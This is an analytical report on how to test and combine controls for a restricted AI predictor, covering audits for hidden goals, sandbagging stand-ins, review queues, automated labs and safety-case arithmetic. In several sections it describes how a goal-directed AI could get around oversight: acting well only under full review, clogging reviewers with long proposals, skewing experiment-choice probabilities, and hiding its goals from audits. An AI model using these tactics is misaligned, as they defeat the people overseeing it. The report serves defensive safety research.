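Taylor and colleagues claim no statistical guarantee, since they had one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice round. But their rules are worth copying because they stop a team from winning by suspecting every model. To win, the investigators had to give every underperforming model at least a 90% probability of underperforming and every harmless one at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

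*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

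Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and received stronger training against confessing. Tools that helped with the first group often made results worse with the second. Operators should therefore use stand-ins made in several different ways, because success against one kind may not carry over to another.

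These audits test whether investigators can discover a hidden goal, whereas a test of the controls measures how much harm the goal can do. Controls can succeed even if nobody discovers the goal. For example, if a predictor can only choose between two approved experiments, the damage is small even if its preference for one of them stays secret. Since the audits failed so often, operators should not rely on controls that work only after somebody has identified the goal.

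### Altering the predictor's own answers

A third kind of stand-in is the real predictor with a few of its estimates changed. Ordinary code might replace a 5% risk of dam failure with 0.5% and leave every other answer alone. This stand-in has the real predictor's knowledge and style, and the testers know exactly which answers are false. They can also produce thousands of trials with little effort.

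The testers should change an intermediate figure that nobody can measure, such as the chance that a cracked dam fails, and recalculate everything that depends on it. They also need an explanation that supports the new figure, or reviewers will notice the mismatch. Changing only the final figure would make the test too easy, because a coherence check would catch it.

Stand-ins written as code follow fixed rules and cannot search for weaknesses in the controls, so they can supplement but not replace human experts and trained models. Altering the predictor's internal activity might produce a more flexible stand-in, but the predictor could react to the alteration itself. LawZero reports that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence researchers had targeted when disturbing the models' internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The disturbances were random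 noise and deletions, so the finding may not apply to subtler changes.

### What a clean result shows

If a stand-in fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate p is roughly 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%.

| Trials without a failure of the controls | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts at that rate |
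|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Three hundred trials without a failure may be enough if a harmful plan needs many successes, but not if one success could cause a disaster and the predictor will have 100 chances. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 tricks, each repeated ten times, and each trick either always works or never does, the testers have only 30 independent trials and a limit of 9.5%.

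The limit applies only to that stand-in, on questions like those in the test. A goal-directed predictor would choose strategies that serve its goal, rather than choosing at random. If one strategy in 500 always defeated the controls, a stand-in that tried 300 at random would have a 55% chance of missing it, but a predictor that could identify it would use it every time.

The same problem arises when the predictor is more capable than the stand-in. A human expert cannot imitate a predictor that understands dams better than any engineer does. Testers can partly compensate by weakening the review, for instance by using reviewers with less time or expertise than the real ones. They can also repeat the test with increasingly capable stand-ins. If the controls catch 60% of false answers, then 45%, then 30%, they are unlikely to work against a much more capable system.

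A stand-in may also recognise the test and behave well, as AI systems sometimes do in evaluations, so testers need to confirm that it pursued its aim. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a secret password, which showed that it had been holding back. For a dam stand-in, testers can count the answers that understated the risk and exclude from the 300 trials any in which it answered honestly.

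This check can't be run on the real predictor, because nobody knows what its aim would be. If the predictor recognises old case files as a test, its good behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it will behave on new ones. Even a stateless predictor could recognise the test, because the question itself can contain clues.

### Searching for dangerous predictors with the same training loss

Besides using stand-ins to test the controls, researchers can test the claim that training rarely produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, meaning that the answers of all predictors in a band deviate from the training target by about the same amount overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. Let C be a limit on how many times larger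 training can make that share. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They propose a way to challenge the claim about R. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starting points and record their losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare.

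Finding a few dangerous predictors would be harder to interpret. A deliberate search could find one even if only one predictor in a billion were dangerous, so researchers would also have to estimate how common they are. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. One possible probe adds random noise to the training steps so that training moves through different networks with similar loss.

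A search that finds nothing cannot confirm the claim, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong places. Random sampling has the same limit as tests with stand-ins. If 300 predictors sampled at random from a band are all safe, up to 1% of that band could still be dangerous. Supporting a figure of one in a million would require reliably testing about three million predictors for danger. The formal definition of danger uses a posterior that nobody can compute for the real world, so researchers might have to start with a small artificial world where they can calculate it exactly.

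Any dangerous predictor they found would make an unusually good stand-in. Its overall training loss would match an honest predictor's, so the testers could not detect it from its average accuracy, and its harmful errors would not come from a rule the testers had written.

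## What the controls cost, and whether to allow experiments

Tests with stand-ins measure how much harm the controls prevent. Operators also need to know how much the controls hinder useful work, because users who find them too slow may work around them or switch to a less restricted AI. In science, the same impatience leads users to ask that the predictor choose experiments, or even run them.

### Measuring the cost

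The dam test described earlier cannot measure how much the controls reduce the predictor's benefit, because none of its four groups received honest answers without controls. Suppose engineers in a fifth group, given honest answers without controls, would strengthen 94% of the dams, compared with 90% for honest answers with controls and 80% for no answers. The predictor would then raise the figure by 14 percentage points without controls and 10 with them, so the controls would remove just over a quarter of its benefit. Reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take about 700 files in each group instead of 200.

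Operators need to break this total down by control to decide which one to loosen. They can do so using old cases and the query log, without releasing uncontrolled answers to people who might act on them.

| Cost | What to measure | Uncontrolled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | Decisions that users made without the answer | Decisions they would have made with it |
| Lost precision | Decisions based on rounded answers | Decisions based on the unrounded answers in the log |
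| Delay | Time from question to release | Time the predictor takes to answer |
| Reviewer labour | Hours spent on reviews, false alarms and investigations | Hours that users would spend checking answers anyway |
| Lost feedback | Accuracy of a predictor retrained once a year | Accuracy of a copy updated every month |

Suppose the scaffold withholds 600 of 10,000 answers in a month. Two people from outside the project check 60 of them at random and judge 54 to be harmless, which suggests that users lost about 540 harmless answers. The harm from each loss depends on what the user did instead. If the fallback model gave nearly the same figure, the user lost a few minutes, but if a town missed a flood warning, the harm could be enormous.

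The precision lost to rounding matters when it changes a decision, so operators should count the changed decisions as well as compare accuracy scores. They should repeat the count for each new predictor, because rounding reduces accuracy most for the most accurate forecasters.

Scientists already check what AI tells them, so the reviewer labour attributed to the controls should include only checking beyond what users would have done themselves. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

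The hardest drawback to see is the loss of feedback. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, so developers can use the results of a deployment only as data for a later training run. Until that run, a predictor that makes errors about one type of battery will keep making them.

Operators can estimate the loss using records from before they deployed the predictor. They could train one copy on data up to January, update another every month, and compare their forecasts for December. Neither copy's answers could have influenced those outcomes, so the monthly updates would not reward influencing them.

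Review also prevents the laboratory from learning whether rejected proposals would have worked. If reviewers turn down 40 proposals as unpromising, the laboratory could test four of them at random to estimate how often the reviewers are wrong. It should not do this with proposals that reviewers rejected as dangerous.

The five losses can overlap, so their sum may exceed the total loss. For example, if an answer arrives too late to use, rounding it causes no further loss.

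### How queues grow

Delay and reviewer labour are closely linked, because reviewers who are almost fully occupied cannot absorb a busy week. Suppose a battery laboratory's reviewers can check an average of μ proposals a week, one at a time, and an average of λ arrive. In the standard model of such a queue, arrivals are random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The average proposal then spends 1/(μ − λ) weeks between arrival and decision. With a capacity of 30 a week, the results are:

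| Proposals per week | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | Half a day |
| 24 | 80% | 1.2 days |
| 27 | 90% | 2.3 days |
| 29 | 97% | 7 days |
| 200 | 100% | No limit, as the backlog grows by 170 a week |

Going from 24 proposals a week to 29 increases the work by about a fifth but makes the average time per proposal six times as long. At 29 a week, one proposal in 20 takes more than three weeks.

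A little extra capacity has an equally large effect. If the laboratory could review 35 proposals a week and received 29, each would again take about 1.2 days. The reviewers would be idle about 17% of the time, and a manager might mistake this for waste and cut the extra capacity. Making reviews more uniform also helps. If every review took the same time, and 29 proposals arrived each week, each would take an average of 3.6 days at the original capacity.

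A goal-directed predictor could exploit the queue by writing proposals that take longer to check. If each review took 10% longer, capacity would fall to about 27 proposals a week, and the backlog at a laboratory with 29 a week would keep growing. The scaffold could make this harder by limiting the length of proposals.

None of these adjustments is enough at 200 proposals a week. The reviewers can check only 30 of them, or 15%, and after ten weeks 1,700 proposals are waiting, which would take 57 weeks to clear even if no more arrived. The laboratory could employ about seven times as many reviewers, cap the number of proposals or review only some of them. If 20 of the 200 could each do serious harm, reviewing all 20 leaves time for ten of the other 180, or about 6%. A sample that small offers almost no protection against a plan that needs only one bad proposal, so protection depends on correctly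 identifying which proposals could do serious harm.

### How Utah loosens medical review

Utah's pilots of AI prescribing show how organisations reduce review in practice. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

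Nolla had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the AI treats only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

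Much of the protection depends on those limits. If doctors found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That rate may be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can kill.

Another Utah pilot reduces human review only if the AI performs well. The company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them. If doctors agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions, they review the next 1,000 requests after the pharmacy receives them. If they agree with more than 99% of those decisions, the company moves to random monthly samples. The AI must pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects warning signs such as suicidality or mania.

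These thresholds allow up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage about 44% of the time, but the second only about 0.5% of the time. The second, larger stage therefore provides most of the assurance, but during it doctors see each case only after the AI has acted.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic also automates prescription renewals. Doctors check the first 250 in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending that pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department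 of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board also complained that the state had not consulted it, though Utah did include board members when it planned the later Nolla pilot. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that such staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

Staged review could also miss a predictor's hidden goals. Agreement with doctors measures ordinary errors, and a goal-directed system could behave well only while people check every case. A stateless predictor cannot count the cases it has handled, but a date or patient number in the question could reveal which stage it is in. Operators should remove such details, return to full review for randomly chosen weeks, and decide in advance which errors would make full review permanent.

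### A growing backlog of untested ideas

A predictor that suggests experiments adds to the queues for review and laboratory work. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

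The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may overrepresent frequent users of AI. Google, which sells the tools the survey studied, helped run it. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing. Still, the pattern is plausible, because scientists mostly spend the time they save on more research, which produces more ideas to test.

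A backlog creates pressure to let AI decide what to test. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Scientists already consult it at an earlier stage. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the academics often asked it what to investigate. On average, they followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, though they may have checked other answers elsewhere.

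A predictor that ranks a backlog of hypotheses has considerable influence over which ones are tested. If a laboratory has 200 hypotheses and can test 30, the ranking determines which 170 go untested. The laboratory could choose 25 from the ranking and draw the other five at random from the rest. This would reduce the predictor's influence and show whether it tends to rank good ideas too low.

The other response to a backlog is to test faster by giving the predictor more direct access to experiments. This access has four main levels.

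| Level of access | Gain in speed | Control that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor suggests experiments | Scientists spend less time designing them | Fixed answer formats |
| People run the experiments it chooses and add the results to later queries | Each round builds on the last | Isolation between queries |
| An automated laboratory runs approved procedures with settings the predictor chooses | The laboratory runs many more tests a day | The ban on automatic execution |
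| A closed loop runs each round and starts the next without approval | Nobody waits for a person between rounds | Human review |

Each level also keeps the weaknesses of the levels above it in the table.

### Why choosing an experiment is an action

A predictor that only suggests experiments still affects the world, because its suggestions influence what people learn. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that Scientist AI should favour experiments with high information gain, meaning those expected to reduce uncertainty about competing theories the most.

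Suppose the battery laboratory wants to know whether its cells fail because of their coating or their electrolyte, and the two are equally likely. Opening the failed cells would reveal a certain kind of damage with probability 0.9 if the coating is at fault and 0.1 if the electrolyte is. This would provide an average of 0.53 bits of the 1 bit of information needed to settle the question. Heating some spare cells would make them fail with probability 0.6 under one theory and 0.4 under the other, so this would provide an average of only 0.03 bits.

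A predictor whose goal was to protect the coating's supplier could give a probability of 0.55 or 0.45 that opening the cells would reveal damage. Opening the cells, the better experiment, would then appear to provide less than 0.01 bits of information, and the laboratory would heat the spare cells instead. Only opening the cells could show that the figures were false, so nobody would find out. To expose this kind of steering, ordinary code could choose one experiment in ten at random from those that have passed a safety review.

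Bengio and colleagues want a separate network to generate experiments, but this network would not provide an independent check on Scientist AI. It learns from simulated experiments in which Scientist AI supplies a theory, predicts the outcome and provides the probabilities needed to calculate the information gain. If those probabilities are skewed, the network will learn to propose skewed experiments.

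When people add the results to later queries, they restore some of the memory that statelessness removes, because the results show which experiment an earlier copy of the predictor chose. A choice among 64 experiments can store 6 bits, so ten rounds can store 60 bits. The scaffold can reduce this memory by mixing in experiments that people chose, without marking which are which. It cannot remove the memory entirely, because later copies need the results to make better predictions.

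People still run every experiment at this level, so they can refuse one or notice that it is going wrong. This slows the project down. If a round takes a month, a project that needs 12 rounds takes a year.

### Automated laboratories with approved procedures

An automated laboratory can run far more tests than people can. In July 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported that their automated chemistry laboratory had collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods. It measured reactions continuously, while earlier systems waited for each one to finish.

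Laboratories can still automate only a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

An automated laboratory is an actuator, so operators must be able to accept the worst result of any instruction the software permits. Suppose chemists approve 20 ingredients, each up to a fixed quantity, and the predictor can mix any four. Code can reject anything outside these limits, whatever the predictor's goals are. But the limits still allow 4,845 combinations of four ingredients, and ingredients that are safe separately may react dangerously together.

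The chemists could review all 190 pairs of ingredients once, which would take just over six weeks at 30 reviews a week. The laboratory could then run thousands of mixtures without reviewing each one. The main attraction of approved procedures is that the labour no longer grows with the number of experiments. By reviewing only pairs, though, the chemists would miss dangers that appear only with three or four ingredients. There are 1,140 sets of three, so they might allow only two ingredients per mixture at first.

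Approval also covers only what happens inside the laboratory. A safe procedure could produce a misleading result or a material that causes harm years after someone starts using it, so people still need to review any decision to use the results elsewhere.

### The case for closing the loop

In a closed loop, experimental results go straight back to the AI, which chooses the next experiment. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that biomedicine needs this because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. AI systems have made progress in mathematics by generating huge numbers of candidates that a computer can check at almost no cost, but a biologist who can run only a few tests has to learn as much as possible from each before choosing the next.

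In the closed loop that Fang and colleagues describe, scientists still decide which experiments to pursue. The AI continuously compares its hypotheses with new results and records which hypothesis led to which result. Under the levels above, this is closer to human-run experiments with automatic record-keeping, and it could provide much of the benefit without letting a predictor start experiments by itself.

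A fully automatic loop saves the most time when a project has many short rounds. For example, it would finish a project with 20 four-hour rounds in a little over three days. If each round also needs a review that takes an average of 1.2 days, the project takes about 27 days. If reviewers are so busy that each review takes a week, it takes 143 days. In that case, giving reviewers more capacity would save much of the time that removing them would.

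Larger rounds further reduce the time lost to review. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, in six rounds of about 6,000, and reduced the production cost by 40% compared with the previous best result. If each round had taken 1.2 days to approve, the approvals would have added about a week in total. One person could not check 6,000 recipes in 1.2 days, but code could check them against the approved limits while the person reviewed the overall plan.

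Scientists can sometimes design all the tests in advance. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds is active. The laboratory can number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, each containing every compound whose number has a 1 in that position. The ten results give the digits of the active compound's number. Reviewers could approve all ten mixtures at once, and choosing each test after seeing the previous result would not reduce the number of tests needed. This assumes that the tests make no errors and that the compounds do not interfere with each other. If either assumption fails, choosing later tests based on earlier results becomes more valuable.

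Closing the loop makes the system much less safe, because it turns the predictor into an agent with memory, a way to act and feedback on what its actions achieved. A goal-directed predictor could try something, see whether it worked and adjust. Good results from stand-ins that could only answer questions would be weak evidence about this system's safety, so operators would need to repeat the tests with stand-ins that control the laboratory.

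### Excluding tampering from the experiment

A system that chooses experiments to reduce uncertainty might find it easier to tamper with the measurements than to learn from them. For example, a sensor altered to always give the same reading would produce very consistent data. Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such tampering from the modeled experiment by asking the AI about a hypothetical world in which its own computations lie outside the experiment, so that no plan it considers involves altering its code or its surroundings in unintended ways.

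This is a sensible precaution for a predictor that answers the question as asked, because it removes a reason the predictor's information-gain calculation might favor tampering. But the exclusion applies only to the hypothetical world. The predictor's instructions still control equipment in the real laboratory, and a goal-directed predictor could use them for its own ends while describing an experiment that contains no tampering.

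Operators therefore also need physical and software barriers. The instruments should write their readings to a log that neither the predictor nor the equipment it controls can change. A technician can hide samples with known properties among the others to detect a faulty or altered sensor. Another laboratory should repeat important measurements with different instruments. These checks protect the data but do not show whether the predictor chose experiments that would avoid an unwelcome result.

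### Whether a restricted predictor would fall behind

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a predictor barred from exploring will always lag behind systems that other laboratories allow to explore. It also makes the more basic objection that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone. If batteries that run hot also fail early, the heat may cause the failures, or a hidden defect may cause both. Heating some batteries and not others can distinguish between the two explanations.

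A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people's statements about causes are usually right. The post's writer answers that a system relying on these assumptions would only index existing knowledge.

The basic objection shows that somebody has to intervene in the world, but it does not have to be the predictor. A predictor can learn that heat causes failures from an experiment that people designed and ran, and its training data can include many such experiments. Bengio and colleagues also plan for people to run new ones. The restricted predictor does lose the ability to choose the next intervention immediately.

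That loss could still matter commercially. If a rival's agent completes 20 rounds in three days and the restricted predictor needs 27 days, a company racing to patent a material may choose the agent. The gap would be much smaller in drug development, where a clinical trial can take years whichever system proposed the drug. The gap could be larger in software and other fields where a computer can run the tests, because review might be the only slow step.

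Nobody can yet measure the gap for Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and they will first serve as guardrails for other AI systems, which does not require a laboratory. For scientific work, a fair comparison would give an agent and a restricted predictor the same problem, budget and equipment, and count the time spent on review and corrections. Until such results exist, a laboratory can start with experiments that people run, and automate the procedures whose worst outcomes its staff already understand.

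## Combining the controls with evidence that the predictor has no goals

How much freedom a predictor can safely have depends partly on how likely it is to have goals. Operators can combine evidence for two claims in one safety argument. The first claim is that training produced a predictor without goals, and the second is that the restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the predictor had goals.

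### Two structures of argument

In a conjunctive argument, every premise must hold. The no-goals leg is conjunctive, and for Scientist AI it might rest on five premises:

- Contextualization kept the predictor from adopting the aims of the people who wrote its training data.
- No training signal depended on the effects of the predictor's answers.
- Nobody chose the data or the prior in order to steer what the predictor would later bring about.
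- Dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce.
- Training did not favour the dangerous ones.

If each of the five premises is 95% likely and they are independent, all five hold with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are not independent, operators can add up the 5% chances that each premise is false. The total is 25%, so the argument holds with a probability of at least 75%.

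Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe both calculations but no longer recommend either for general use, because the results fall as an argument grows, largely regardless of its structure. Splitting each of the five premises in two and giving every half 95% would lower the product to 60% without any change to the predictor. A false premise would remove support for the claim that the predictor has no goals, but would not show that it has any, so treating the missing 23% as the chance of goals is cautious.

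In a disjunctive argument, one sound leg is enough. A hidden goal causes harm only if the predictor has one and the controls fail to contain it, so the risk is at most

(chance of goals) × (chance that the controls fail if there are goals).

If there is a 10% chance that the predictor has goals and a 5% chance that the controls fail when it does, the risk is 0.5%. If the controls fail half the time when it has goals, the risk is 5%. If they always fail in that case, the risk is 10%, the same as without the controls.

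This multiplication is always valid, but the second factor must be the controls' failure rate against a predictor that has goals. A rate measured on unintentional errors, or with weak stand-ins for such a predictor, may be far lower.

### How much a second leg adds

Safety engineers have used multi-legged arguments for years. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, included one for the software that shuts down the reactor. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) analyses such arguments by dividing each leg into a claim, evidence and assumptions.

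Suppose the claim is that the shutdown software fails less than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs it. A run of 4,603 tests without a failure supports this with 99% confidence, assuming the tests resemble real emergencies. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot remove the added doubt. Similarly, testing a predictor's controls on thousands more old dam cases would not help much if the predictor could recognise old cases as tests.

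A second leg with different assumptions can help. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg's assumptions have a 90% chance of being true, and the leg gives 90% confidence if they are, so one leg alone gives 81% confidence. How much a second leg adds depends on how likely both sets of assumptions are to be false.

| Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence from two legs |
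|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

These figures are conservative because they are calculated as if two sound legs were no more convincing than one. The gain is larger when one leg is a mathematical proof, which leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true. If the proof and the tests each have an independent 10% chance of false assumptions, pairing them gives 98.1% confidence.

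Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely even for legs that look very different. An engineer who learns that one assumption was false has reason to think the team misunderstood the system in other ways too. For example, operators who discover that their predictor was selected for the effects of its answers should also recheck their assumptions about its controls.

### When the doubts may be multiplied

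Two backup systems that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies do not necessarily fail together only once in a million, because some emergencies are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is justified. One system, or "channel", can be complex and merely reliable. The other must be so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that there is a real chance it will never fail at all. The probability that both fail in a given emergency is then at most

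(chance that the complex channel fails) × (chance that the simple channel is imperfect).

The proof needs three conditions. First, a perfect channel must be one that cannot fail in any emergency, so that perfection is a fixed property of the channel. Second, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Third, learning that the simple channel is imperfect must not change the chance that the complex one fails. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the result to special cases in which one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect.

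Having no goals resembles perfection, since it is a fixed property of the whole predictor. But treating the predictor as the possibly perfect channel and the controls as the reliable one breaks the last condition, because a predictor with goals would choose the answers that the controls handle worst, and so make them fail more often.

A very simple control is more likely to be flawless. Suppose 50 lines of code reject everything except five approved answers. If the code has no flaw, the predictor cannot get around it by choosing its answers cleverly. The calculation already assumes that the predictor will exploit any flaw. With a 10% chance that the predictor has goals and a 1% chance that the code has a flaw, the chance of both is 0.1%, provided that the two are independent. They might not be if the predictor helped to write or check the code.

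This figure covers only answers outside the list. The code cannot establish that the five approved answers are harmless, because that depends on facts about the world. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that aircraft monitors are only as good as the properties they check.

People's estimates of the two probabilities can also be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for causes that would defeat both channels. In their example, this term is one in 100,000, the complex channel fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and the simple channel has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The total probability of failure is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from shared causes. British nuclear guidance advises assessors never to claim a figure below one in 100,000 for such causes.

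A backup can fail because it shares a mechanism with the system it backs up. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 bound for London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. A scaffold would have the same weakness if it consulted a separately trained judge only when the predictor itself reported a high risk.

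Operators who are unsure how likely the predictor is to have goals, and how likely the controls are to fail if it does, can use a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose they are 95% confident that the chance of goals is below 10%, and 90% confident that the controls would fail less than 5% of the time against such goals. They can then be at least 85% confident that the combined risk is below 0.5%. This holds even if the two doubts are not independent, but it sets no useful limit on the risk if either claim is wrong, which could be up to 15% likely.

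### Why the legs are likely to fail together

A predictor that can hide its goals from an audit is probably also better at getting harmful answers past reviewers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a predictor has goals. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it hides them badly and a 40% chance that it hides them well. The controls fail 2% of the time if it hides them badly and 50% of the time if it hides them well, or about 21% of the time on average. Before any audit, the chance that the predictor has goals and the controls fail is therefore 20% × 21%, or about 4.2%.

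Now suppose an audit catches every bad hider, misses every good one and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that the predictor has goals falls from 20% to 9%. But a predictor that has goals despite passing must be a good hider, so the controls' failure rate rises from 21% to 50%. The risk is 4.5%, slightly higher than before the audit. Operators who kept using the old failure rate would calculate it as 1.9%.

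The audit was still worth doing, because it could have exposed a predictor with goals. But its clean result ruled out only cases that the controls would nearly always have stopped. An audit reduces the combined risk only if it can find some of the goals that the controls would miss. An audit of the training process might do this, since it does not depend on how well the finished predictor behaves.

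Shared data, models and staff can also cause the controls and the evidence that the predictor has no goals to fail together. If one AI model searches for hidden goals and also reviews answers, a flaw in that model could make it miss a hidden goal and then let harmful answers through. Tampered training data could affect both the predictor and the judge. If the same team defines the harm, tests for goals and designs the controls, it may overlook the same danger each time.

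If the chance of such a shared failure is 1%, the risk in the earlier example rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Reducing the controls' failure rate from 5% to 1% would lower the risk only to 1.1%. Replacing the shared model or team may be the better use of money, because it could bring the risk back to 0.5%.

Recent failures of AI agents fit this pattern. Lu and Bengio reviewed several incidents from 2026 and found that poor judgement by the models often combined with weak permissions and monitoring. These agents had far more ways to act than a predictor has, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a predictor's controls would fail.

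### What LawZero's theorem proves

The most detailed mathematical support for the no-goals leg is Theorem 5.26 in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell and C_bad are the R and C from the proposed search for dangerous predictors. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, and C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share. The formal premises are that such a limit exists and that training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start.

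The proof limits the share of dangerous predictors in each band, then averages those limits across bands. Suppose training ends in band A 70% of the time and in band B 30% of the time. At the start, one predictor in a million was dangerous in A and one in two million in B. If C_bad is 100, the dangerous shares after training are at most one in 10,000 in A and one in 20,000 in B. The weighted average of these limits is 0.85 in 10,000, which is below the theorem's bound of one in 10,000. No other mix of these bands could exceed the bound, because an average is never higher than the largest value in it.

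A tiny R_shell is not enough by itself, because training could increase the dangerous share. If R_shell were one in a trillion and training could multiply the dangerous share by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training receives no signal about the effects of deployment, so nothing directs it towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger correlated with something that does affect training, such as how steeply the loss changes when the weights change. They suggest checking whether such features distinguish dangerous predictors from others with the same loss. If they do, C_bad may be large.

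The argument for a small R_shell treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and every direction is equally likely. On average, 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000 questions. If causing the harm requires at least 2%, the share of dangerous predictors is at most about 10^−850 by the paper's formula.

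Real networks make errors in some directions more often than in others, because the same weights produce all the answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary widely with little change in loss.

### Testing the sparsity argument against a single goal

The figure of 10^−20,000 in the mental-health chatbot illustration has a similar weakness, because a single hidden goal could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a billion had such a goal, R_shell would be at least one in a billion, which is about the probability of only four or five independent errors with a 1% chance each.

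Bengio and colleagues reply that R_shell already counts every dangerous predictor, whether its errors come from a hidden goal or from ordinary inaccuracy. They add that a hidden goal would still have to produce the whole pattern of harmful errors, and they expect that pattern to be rare at any given loss. Such a goal would also have to appear in the predictor's explanations or cause errors that training penalizes.

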